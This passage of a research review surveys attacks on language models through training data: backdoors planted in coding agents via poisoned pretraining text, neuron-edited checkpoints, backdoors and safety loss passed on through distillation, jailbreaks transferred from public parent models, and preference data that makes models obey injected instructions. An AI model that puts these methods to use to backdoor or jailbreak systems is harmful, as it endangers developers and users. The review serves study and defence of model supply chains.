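This is surprising, because the dialogues look much more like what the agent does in use. Hu and colleagues suggest that this similarity is a weakness. A dialogue teaches the model a way of responding in conversations, and post-training consists of conversations that teach it to respond differently. The prose teaches something closer to a fact, which the model can use in any format, and clean post-training contains nothing that would correct it. Similarly, a person who learns from a manual that a certain alarm means "close the valve" can act on it in a plant they have never visited, and practice with other alarms won't make them forget it.

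Some evidence supports this explanation. After SFT, the backdoor worked almost equally well on company paths that had appeared in the poisoned text (92.2 percent) and on new ones (92.0 percent), so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. But the team did not examine the models' activations for anything like a stored fact. The two kinds of poison also differed in variety, with 50 styles of prose and 20 of dialogue. A fairer comparison would give both the same variety and then test whether a few clean documents contradicting the rule could remove the backdoor.

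Developers can fairly easily spot and filter out fake chat transcripts in a web corpus, but those were the weaker attack. The stronger attack, putting false statements in plausible technical documents, is harder to detect because those statements look like millions of others.

### Planted opinions and the effect of model size

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and expect the problem to be at least as severe in commercial models. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they planted opinions. They took three pairs of rival companies and, for each pair, added short questions and answers favouring one company to the pretraining data. To test a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model with no preference would choose the company favoured by the planted data about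 half the time.

Each model was pretrained on about 40 tokens per parameter and then underwent SFT on clean data. The table shows how far the poison shifted the models' preferences when it made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining text and, for three levels of poisoning, how much of the shift remained after SFT.

| Model size (weights) | Shift before SFT, 0.1% poison (points) | Shift after SFT, 0.1% poison (points) | Kept at 0.1% | Kept at 0.01% | Kept at 0.001% |
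|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

The two largest models kept less of the preference than the smallest did at every level. The percentages are imprecise because the tests used 60 question-and-answer pairs. A shift of 2.6 points is less than two pairs, so the larger models may have kept a small preference or none.

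The two studies conflict partly because they define success differently. Graf and colleagues divided the effect after SFT by the effect before it. That calculation makes no sense for the agents, which could hardly show the backdoor before SFT taught them the format. For the company path, the possible comparison is between the end of SFT and the end of post-training. Over that period, the 32-sample rate went from 14.2 to 13.1 percent in the smallest agent, from 55.9 to 51.9 percent in the middle one, and from 92.0 to 92.7 percent in the largest. All three kept over nine-tenths of their rate at the end of SFT. Nearly all the advantage of size was therefore present by then, and it might reflect how well larger models learn a rule and apply it in a new setting as much as how well they retain it.

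The kind of poison also differed. The planted opinions were examples of answers, so they were more like Hu and colleagues' dialogues than their stated rules, and those dialogues did badly at every model size. Removing the speaker labels from the opinions didn't help them last. At 1.3 billion weights, the shift after SFT was 2.6 points with user and assistant labels and slightly below zero without them. So the plain format probably wasn't the only reason the stated rules lasted.

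Repetition is another possible explanation. Each set of planted opinions had only 40 different examples of about 40 words. To fill 0.1 percent of the corpus for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each example would have to appear about 26,000 times. The agents' poisoned data consisted of half a million documents on different subjects. A model trained on the same sentences thousands of times may learn to reproduce them without learning much that carries over to the chat format. The larger models in Graf and colleagues' study also trained on more text, so the examples were repeated more often, while the agents all trained on the same 100 billion tokens regardless of size.

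Finally, an opinion has no trigger. It appears when the model is asked to compare two companies. SFT includes many requests for advice or comparisons, so clean training can change how the model answers them, whereas almost nothing in SFT resembles a backdoor's trigger. That could explain why opinions fade, but not why they fade more in larger models, which may simply learn more from the same SFT data. Earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues also complicates this explanation, because planted preferences survived post-training in their models of up to 7 billion weights.

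These experiments don't establish a general law about model size. Larger models seem better at learning a hidden rule from varied text, and *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors persisted better in larger models. Opinions planted through a few repeated examples may well depend on size differently. Testing this would require planting both a rule and an opinion in each model of a single set, using equally varied text for both. The models would also need to have more than 4 billion weights, the most that Hu and colleagues had the resources to test.

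### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuning dataset or a finished model avoids most of the training that poisoned pretraining data has to survive. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Coding agents are an obvious target because running commands is part of their normal work.

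*Malice in Agentland*, a study of the same supply chain, describes a less obvious way to poison an agent's training. Developers often train an agent on records of another agent doing tasks. An attacker who controls a website or tool used by that other agent can influence its actions, and so poison the records without tampering with the dataset directly. *Malice in Agentland* tested this method, poisoned fine-tuning data, and base models that already had a backdoor, and all three worked. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80 percent success when triggered. Four guardrail models and one defence that inspects the weights failed to detect or prevent this behaviour.

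An attacker who has a model's weights may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Although this is not strictly poisoning, a customer who downloads the model faces the same problem of a hidden backdoor.

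The usual checks on shared models are designed to find files that run malicious code when loaded, which criminals have uploaded to public model libraries. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that a behaviour stored in the weights passes these checks, and argues that nothing distinguishes it from any other ability until the trigger appears. That claim is too strong for edited models, because Microsoft also found that frontier agents could identify the anomalous edits. A handful of altered neurons is probably easier to detect than a backdoor learned through ordinary training, which can be spread over many weights.

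If a customer fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own clean data, a backdoor may survive because the data is unlikely to contain the trigger. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, so the same training could weaken the original developer's protections while leaving the backdoor mostly intact.

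## What a model inherits from its teacher or its base model

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so it keeps whatever the fine-tuning does not change. Behaviour can also pass between models that share no weights through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. The two models may differ in size, design and developer. Developers often combine both methods by fine-tuning a downloaded model on a larger model's answers.

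### Written answers and probabilities

The simplest kind of distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's written answers. The student learns which tokens the teacher produced, but not how likely the teacher was to produce others.

A student can learn more if the developer has the teacher's probabilities. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard loss, which for a language model is

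(1 − α) × [−log p_S(y)] + α × Σ p_T(v) × log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)].

Here y is the correct token from the dataset, p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, v runs over every possible token, and α sets the teacher's weight. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities in that sum by dividing the models' raw scores by a temperature. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the teacher's less likely tokens have more influence on the student's training.

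Suppose a teacher model would start its answer to some request with a refusal 70 percent of the time and with help the other 30 percent. The teacher's probabilities reveal both tendencies, including a weakness that might not appear in the written data, because each written answer contains only one of them. Many commercial models provide only text, however, so their students have to learn from written answers.

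### Whether the student loses safety

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, found that training a student model on a safe teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, including English, Russian, Hindi and Bengali, to OpenAI's o1-mini, then fine-tuned three smaller models on its answers with LoRA. The test had 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, six of which, including Korean, Swahili and Javanese, were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered unsafely, as judged by GPT-4o. The teacher's rate was 3.1 percent.

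| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The rise for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two rises persisted across several random seeds. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

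Qwen gave more unsafe answers after the training partly because its language skills improved. Most of the increase came from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.0 to 14.1 percent. Before the training, Qwen had seemed safer in Swahili partly because 87 percent of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant. As that share fell, the share of unsafe answers rose.

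Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that about a third of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" examples, which were safe but close to harmful subjects, such as careful replies to unsafe role play. The last column of the table supports this, since removing those examples made two of the students safer than they had been originally. Removing them also left less training data, so a random selection of the same size would be a useful comparison. The second is that the students forgot some of their earlier training. Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems did fall, from 70.4 to 62.6 percent, but it fell slightly further with simple refusals, which made the model safer, so forgetting mathematics and losing safety don't always go together. The third is that students amplify their teacher's weaknesses, which has little support here because every student had the same teacher.

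*To Distill or Not to Distill*, a comparison of distillation methods that the team also cites, found that every method could weaken safety. The damage was about 50 percent greater when students matched the teacher's probabilities than when they trained only on its text. The suggested reasons are that students matching probabilities become less certain about individual tokens and that their answers drift in meaning.

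Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusal, so the teacher may not have caused all of this. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small safety-trained models on Dolly, the harmless instruction dataset, once with plain SFT and once with the combined loss above, giving equal weight to the dataset's answers and a larger model's probabilities. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

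| Student | Benchmark | Before | Plain SFT | With a teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

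The teacher clearly made Llama less safe on HarmBench, and probably Gemma too, but in the other comparisons the two methods did about equally well. Much of the safety loss in distillation is therefore probably the loss that further training usually causes.

These models trained on text in chat format, with special markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's. Leaving out the markers during distillation reduced the damage, for instance from 51.4 to 19.2 percent for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, although the students also learned less. Budathoki and colleagues found the large rise only when both the teacher and the student used the chat format. Gemma's rate was 18.3 percent when only the student used it and 16.9 percent when only the teacher did. These results suggest that the combination matters more than the student's format alone, which the researchers conclude is the main cause.

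### Whether a student can inherit robustness

Distillation can also pass on resistance to attacks. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a student can acquire part of the robustness of a teacher trained to withstand altered inputs, and more if the training includes examples designed to fool the teacher or the student. The Llama student that trained on o1-mini's simple refusals is a modest example of this.

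Robust teachers can still produce weak students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found this with some of the most robust image classifiers. The usual explanation is that a small student can't match a much larger teacher, but the students' robustness did not follow the teachers' architectures closely enough for that to be the whole reason.

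Mason-Williams and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that student models copy their teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. They trained over 4,000 models on images, sounds and short texts, and compared each student with control models that had learned without the teacher. When a student became measurably more like its teacher, their agreement usually rose more on items the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. In a test with a small language model, students also copied an error the researchers had planted.

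This asymmetry may arise partly because agreement on the teacher's mistakes starts much lower and has more room to rise. If a control model already agrees with the teacher on 95 percent of the items the teacher gets right, distillation can add at most 5 points there. Even if this explains the asymmetry, the student still inherits the mistakes it copies. The study also found that accuracy often improved most with a teacher that gave every answer equal probability, so a student's improvement doesn't prove that it learned much from its teacher.

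### Jailbreaks that transfer from student to teacher

Attackers often can't experiment freely on the model they want to break, but they can look for jailbreaks on a model they control and hope these also work on the target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested when jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts.

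To measure how alike two models are, they recorded each model's activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, then

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

Two models that share 60 of every 100 neighbours have a similarity score of 60/140, or 0.43. The more strongly a prompt broke one model, the more likely it was to break the other, and for very similar models the first was never a poor predictor of the second. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

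The team then deliberately made models more similar. They trained three students only on the answers that other developers' models, the teachers, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. After this training, jailbreaks that worked well on the students succeeded more often on the teachers, whether they were existing prompts or new ones optimised against the student. A provider that watches for harmful requests would have no reason to flag the queries used to train such a student.

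Angell and colleagues explain this by arguing that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents the prompt, so models that represent prompts similarly have similar flaws. The published version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), treats transfer more as a result of this similarity than as a by-product of safety training. The account fits Chang and colleagues' finding that nearly the same prompts jailbreak models from the same pretraining run. It also fits *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), where attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations worked on that model but did not transfer to others, as the account would predict if the other models' representations were different.

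However, the distillation experiment's transfer score could rise even if the student became no more like its teacher. The score averages over the prompts that strongly break the student, and training changes which prompts those are. If the student became harder to break, the remaining prompts might be ones that work on almost any model, which would raise the score. Training another copy of the student on a third model's harmless answers would help rule this out.

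### Attacks on the private descendants of a public model

A fine-tuned model usually resembles its parent far more closely than a student resembles a teacher. Many companies build private products on public models, so an attacker may be able to study the parent for as long as they like. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps the attacker. They took eight public chat models and made five descendants of each by fine-tuning on general instructions, code or mathematics. They optimised prompts for 100 harmful requests on the public model, without querying the descendant under attack. Their own method also used the other four descendants, as stand-ins for models an attacker could fine-tune from the parent, to estimate which prompts would transfer. The table shows the average success rate against the descendants, from the least to the most vulnerable of the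 eight families.

| What the attacker could use | Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The public parent and four other descendants | The team's own | 62.6–89.0 |
| The public parent | GCG | 9.4–39.6 |
| The private descendant itself | GCG | 29.6–70.2 |
| Neither | Best of four others | 11.0–40.2 |

The 40.2 percent figure is misleading because that method had optimised its prompts partly on the parent model, Llama 2 7B. For the other seven families, the best attack that didn't use the parent succeeded at most 25.4 percent of the time.

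Comparing the 62.6–89.0 percent success rates with these figures exaggerates the value of having the parent, because the team's method is also a better attack. A fairer comparison uses the same method on the wrong parent. Prompts optimised on one public model often succeeded over 60 percent of the time against descendants of a different one, although the average was only about 37 percent when the source was Llama 2 13B. The matching parent usually gave the best result, with at least one exception. Knowing the parent therefore helps, but keeping its identity secret would not stop a strong attack.

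The type of fine-tuning made little difference. Attack success rates were 66 to 85 percent against descendants fine-tuned with LoRA. Reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered the rates by 5 to 13 percentage points compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, to between 54 and 76 percent. Storing the weights at lower precision, as many companies do to save memory, did not consistently protect the models.

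Tan and colleagues argue that the parent's activations already show which prompts will transfer. Linear probes on the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B predicted transfer to an unseen descendant with at least about 75 percent accuracy. But in the main test, only about a quarter of GCG's prompts worked on Llama 2 7B's descendants. If the share was similar in the probes' data, always predicting failure would have been about as accurate.

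### Backdoors passed on through distillation

A model built on a backdoored base model can keep the backdoor because it keeps most of the weights. A distilled student learns only from its teacher's outputs, which may contain little trace of the backdoor if the trigger never appears in the distillation data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama 2 models with known kinds of backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, these teachers gave harmful answers to between 10 and 93 percent of requests. The researchers distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model by training it to match the teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. No student gave harmful answers to more than 6 percent of requests, and the trigger raised each student's rate by at most 3 percentage points.

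The triggers were made rare so that nobody would set them off by accident, and they hardly ever occurred in Alpaca. The researchers therefore built a trigger from several ordinary words that seldom appear together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour without changing what it writes. The student learns these shifts from thousands of harmless examples, and they add up when all the words appear at once. After the researchers removed the examples that contained any of the words, the student's backdoor grew stronger as they gradually put those examples back.

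In the main experiments, which used Llama 3 models, the attack's success rate on student models reached about 60 percent in the best case. It was 23.9 percent when the attacker had planned only for Alpaca and the user distilled on Alpaca. Other experiments tested different pairs of models and a harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, with trigger (%) | Harmful, no trigger (%) | French, with trigger (%) | French, no trigger (%) |
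|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The Qwen student gave harmful answers 63.3 percent of the time with the trigger and 45.3 percent without it, so most of what it inherited was a general loss of safety. In Mistral, the trigger for harmful answers had no effect. A developer would probably notice that such students were unsafe. The French backdoor stayed much more specific to its trigger when passed on, even between models from different developers.

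The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must control the teacher's training and guess roughly what data the user will choose, though triggers chosen for one general dataset often worked on others. The user must also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. De Muri and colleagues did not test students trained only on the teacher's written answers, which carry less information about the other answers the teacher could have produced.

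### Subliminal learning

A teacher model's outputs can pass on traits that nobody can see in them. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. The researcher then trains a student model on the results and asks it questions about animals. The student often shares the teacher's preference, even though its training data contained only numbers.

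In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and failed when they had been initialised independently. A linear approximation shows why a shared start helps. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, such a change shifts the model's output by about J × Δ_T, where J is a matrix that depends on the starting weights and the text. A student with the same starting weights takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is Δ_S = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ_T, where η is the step size, so

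Δ_S · Δ_T = η × |J × Δ_T|² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's change, and usually move partly towards it, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, because two models trained separately would not link the same number patterns to the same trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that this claim is too strong. The researchers used small Pythia models whose initial weights and order of pretraining data they could vary separately, and counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

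| Relation between the starting models | Students above every control (%) | Median rise in those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

The rise is in the probability of naming the animal. Even the last row is more than chance would produce, but the typical effect is far smaller than between copies of one model. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also required training the student for so long that it became worse at predicting text in general.

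Sharing a starting model with the teacher mattered less when students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The preference for an animal then passed between different models, and identical models had no consistent advantage. This may be because the teacher gives the animal's name some probability even where the text does not mention it. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of one version of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared when a Pythia model taught a larger one.

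It is still unclear what in a teacher's written numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that it depends on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of the numbers can be enough to pass on some of the preference. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent as much of the preference as they did from the original numbers. Students from a second model family acquired only 5 to 36 percent as much. Someone checking the examples one at a time would not notice a difference in frequencies.

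Most of this work concerns preferences for particular animals, which don't affect security. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which a backdoor passed to a student this way. A developer who trains a model on answers from another copy of the same base model therefore has the most reason to check where that copy came from, since filtering the answers may not remove what the copy passes on.

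## When weaknesses in the weights and attacks in the prompt combine

A trigger backdoor does nothing until someone supplies the trigger, and the trigger has no effect on an ordinary model. By contrast, fine-tuning that weakens refusal makes a model comply with harmful requests more often even without a jailbreak, and many jailbreaks work on models that nobody has tampered with. Combining the two might do about as much harm as their separate effects suggest, or it might do far more, in which case a developer who tested each one alone would underestimate the risk.

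### Measuring a combined effect

To find out, a tester needs four attack success rates from the same requests and the same judge.

| | Plain request | Request with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | p₀₀ | p₀₁ |
| Model with altered training | p₁₀ | p₁₁ |

If the two effects simply added up, the last rate would be p₀₀ + (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀). The interaction is the actual rate minus this sum, which simplifies to

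p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to test whether two risk factors together cause more disease than expected from their separate effects, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains.

A second version uses log-odds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and L is the natural logarithm of the odds. The interaction is then

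L₁₁ − L₁₀ − L₀₁ + L₀₀.

It is zero if the altered training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor with and without the attack.

The probability and log-odds versions of the interaction can give different results. Suppose the success rate is 0.02 with neither change, 0.20 with the altered training alone, 0.20 with the attack alone and 0.75 with both. In probability, the interaction is 0.75 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.37, so the pair produces 37 more successes per 100 requests than it would if the separate effects simply added. The corresponding odds are about 0.0204, 0.25, 0.25 and 3. Each change alone multiplies the odds by 12.25, and applying both multipliers gives odds of 3.06, or a rate of 0.754. The log-odds interaction is therefore about −0.02, which is practically zero.

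The probability version is the better guide to harm. In this example, removing either the altered training or the attack would prevent 55 of every 75 successes, which matters when deciding what to fix first. *Associations of perceived neighborhood factors and Alzheimer's disease polygenic score with cognition* similarly calls this kind of measure more relevant to public health because it reflects absolute differences in risk.

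The log-odds version is better for checking whether one change affects how the other works. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the same mechanism can produce interactions of opposite signs on the probability scale. If a model starts at 0.40 and each change multiplies the odds by 6, the rate is 0.40 with neither change, 0.80 with either one alone and 0.96 with both. The interaction in probability is −0.24, although neither change has affected how the other works. Both versions are therefore worth reporting, along with the four rates. *Interaction of HPV16 and Cutaneous HPV in Head and Neck Cancer* reports both versions for two kinds of virus.

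The interaction sometimes has the same sign in probability and in log-odds. In the earlier invented fine-tuning example, the success rates were 0.05 with neither change, 0.30 after fine-tuning, 0.20 with the jailbreak and 0.40 with both. The interaction is −0.05 in probability and −1.1 in log-odds. The two changes partly overlapped, since some requests that had needed the jailbreak succeeded without it after fine-tuning.

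Judge errors distort the interaction more in log-odds than in probability. Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 10 percent of failures as successes. Rates of 0.02, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.75 then appear as 0.116, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.70. The interaction in probability shrinks from 0.37 to 0.30, but in log-odds it rises from about zero to 0.9, because false positives inflate the lowest rate most. A tester would conclude that the attack multiplies the odds of success by a factor two and a half times as large on the altered model as on the original, when the true factors are about the same. Estimating an interaction also takes roughly twice as many prompts per cell as estimating a simple difference with the same precision, because an interaction combines the errors of four rates instead of two.

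### Preference data that makes a model obey injected instructions

Shao and colleagues designed poisoned preference data, which they call PoisonedAlign, to make a model more obedient to injected instructions in general, with no fixed trigger. In their controlled experiment with the public preference dataset ORCA-DPO, poisoning raised the average success rate of injections against Llama-3-8b-Instruct from 0.37 to 0.70 and hardly changed capability scores.

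This comes close to a pure interaction. Without an injection, the input contains no attacker's task, so p₀₀ and p₁₀ are both essentially zero. The interaction in probability is therefore the full difference p₁₁ − p₀₁, or 0.33. It can't be calculated in log-odds, because the logarithm of zero odds is not a finite number.

The figure of 0.33 comes from a strict measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the model completes the attacker's task and not the user's. A looser measure requires only that the model complete the attacker's task. The table shows both measures for the models trained on ORCA-DPO.

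| Model | Strict, clean | Strict, poisoned | Loose, clean | Loose, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

For Llama 3, the loose measure rose by only 0.15. The difference between the two measures is the share of answers that did both tasks, which fell from 0.19 to 0.01. So a little under half of the 0.33 rise came from the model completing the attacker's task more often, and the rest came from it no longer also doing the user's task. The second change still helps an attacker, because a shopper might be suspicious of a product summary followed by an unrelated answer but could mistake the attacker's text alone for the summary.

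The effect of poisoning also varied widely between tasks. When the injected task was spam detection and the user's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, poisoning raised the strict rate from 0 to 0.72. When both tasks were sentiment analysis, the rate was 0.93 with or without poisoning, so there was little room for an increase.

The poisoned pairs all introduced the embedded instruction with the same wording, which combined several simpler tricks. To see whether the model had learned only that wording, Shao and colleagues tested four simpler injection methods that the poisoned pairs had not used. All four succeeded more often against the poisoned Llama 3 than against the clean one, which suggests that the model learned something broader than a trigger phrase. But most of the simpler methods are ingredients of the combined one, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.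 Injections with an unrelated design would be a better test.

Comparisons with other kinds of poisoning also suggest that the embedded instructions matter. On a second preference dataset, HH-RLHF, PoisonedAlign raised the strict rate for Llama 3 by 0.27. Reversing the preferences in ordinary pairs raised it by 0.01, and planting a fixed keyword as a trigger lowered it by 0.01. Using the wording that normally introduces an injection as the trigger, with no injected instruction in the poisoned examples, raised it by 0.11.

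The method also worked through SFT. It raised the strict rate for GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, by 0.20 with HH-RLHF and 0.17 with ORCA-DPO. For Llama 3, SFT raised the rate by 0.09 and 0.11, less than DPO did.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) criticizes studies of this kind for typically assuming an attacker with a lot of control over the training data. In Shao and colleagues' study, the attacker only had to add examples, but added one for every ten clean ones. At that ratio, the full HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 169,000 pairs, would need nearly 17,000 poisoned ones. Far fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did for simple backdoors planted in pretraining. Shao and colleagues varied the ratio only with small datasets, so their results don't show which matters more.

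### Jailbreaks that are also in the training data

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct combination. They fine-tuned commercial and open models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In some versions, they added a jailbreak or another cue to the training prompts and used the same cue in testing. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 60 requests, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. A higher score can therefore mean fewer refusals, more useful answers or both.

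GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples. It scored 0.7 or more when the training and test prompts also contained a style instruction that was not a jailbreak by itself. Some meaningless triggers also raised the scores of commercial models. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were inconsistent, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how capable a model is.

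They also found that the jailbreaks that worked best as prompts on the original models tended to be the most harmful when trained in. The correlation remained after they excluded jailbreaks that had scored zero on the original models. They caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that were effective as prompts alone, and the correlation depends heavily on those.

A correlation like this doesn't require any interaction in log-odds. Suppose two jailbreaks succeed 5 and 20 percent of the time on the original model, and training multiplies the odds of success by 12 for both, so there is no interaction. Their success rates become 39 and 75 percent. The stronger prompt still succeeds more often, and the gap between the two has grown from 15 percentage points to 36.

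Murphy and colleagues tested all four conditions of the comparison for some jailbreaks: the original model and the model trained on plain harmful examples, each with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreaks generally had limited effect on the original models. Using them in prompts after plain harmful training had only part of the effect they had when the training data also included them. Including jailbreaks in the training data is a fifth condition that doesn't belong in the interaction formula, because the weights come from different training.

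The extra harm in the fifth condition may simply come from a trained association. Just as the bookshop assistant in the first section learned to rhyme when a customer mentioned marigolds, a model that has only seen harmful requests answered when a certain cue is present could learn to comply when the cue appears. This would explain why a harmless instruction about style can work about as well as a trigger. It would also fit the studies of conditional misalignment, where prompts that resembled the training context brought out the worst behaviour.

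Two further tests would help separate a general weakness from a trained association. The first is to remove the cue from the test prompts. If the model remains just as harmful, the cue must have made training more effective in general. The second is to replace the cue with an unrelated jailbreak. A model with a general weakness should also be more vulnerable to that jailbreak, while a model that has learned an association should respond mainly to the original cue. The main comparisons in *Jailbreak-Tuning* always tested models with the cue they were trained on, so they can't show which of these the model learned. In PoisonedAlign, the vulnerability extends at least partly to attacks other than the one used in training, as the second test would require for a general weakness.

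*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a model fine-tuned towards an evil persona. Jailbreaks that matched the persona moved the model's activations strongly in the direction associated with it, while direct harmful instructions left them near their usual level. This looks like a case where the prompt has to fit the weakness that fine-tuning created. However, the experiment compared jailbreaks that had succeeded with direct instructions that had failed, and selecting prompts this way would exaggerate any difference between the two kinds.

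### How prompt length depends on a model's hidden tendencies

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a theory of how training and prompts combine. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. If a is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, the probability of a text s is

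P(s) = a × P₋(s) + (1 − a) × P₊(s),

where P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good components give it.

A prompt changes the balance because it is more probable under one component than the other. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the bad component after prompt s are

log[a / (1 − a)] + log[P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Training sets the first term of the log-odds, and the prompt sets the second. If each sentence of the prompt adds β to the second term on average, the log-odds after n sentences are about βn − log(1/a). The bad component therefore becomes as likely as the good one after about log(1/a) / β sentences.

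The main theorem gives a length that is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1:

n = (1/β) × [log(1/a) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

The prompt length depends only weakly on a. Safety training that cuts a from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ makes the bad component ten thousand times less likely at the start, but it only triples log(1/a), from 4.6 to 13.8. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the prompt length rises from 1.7 to 3.5 sentences.

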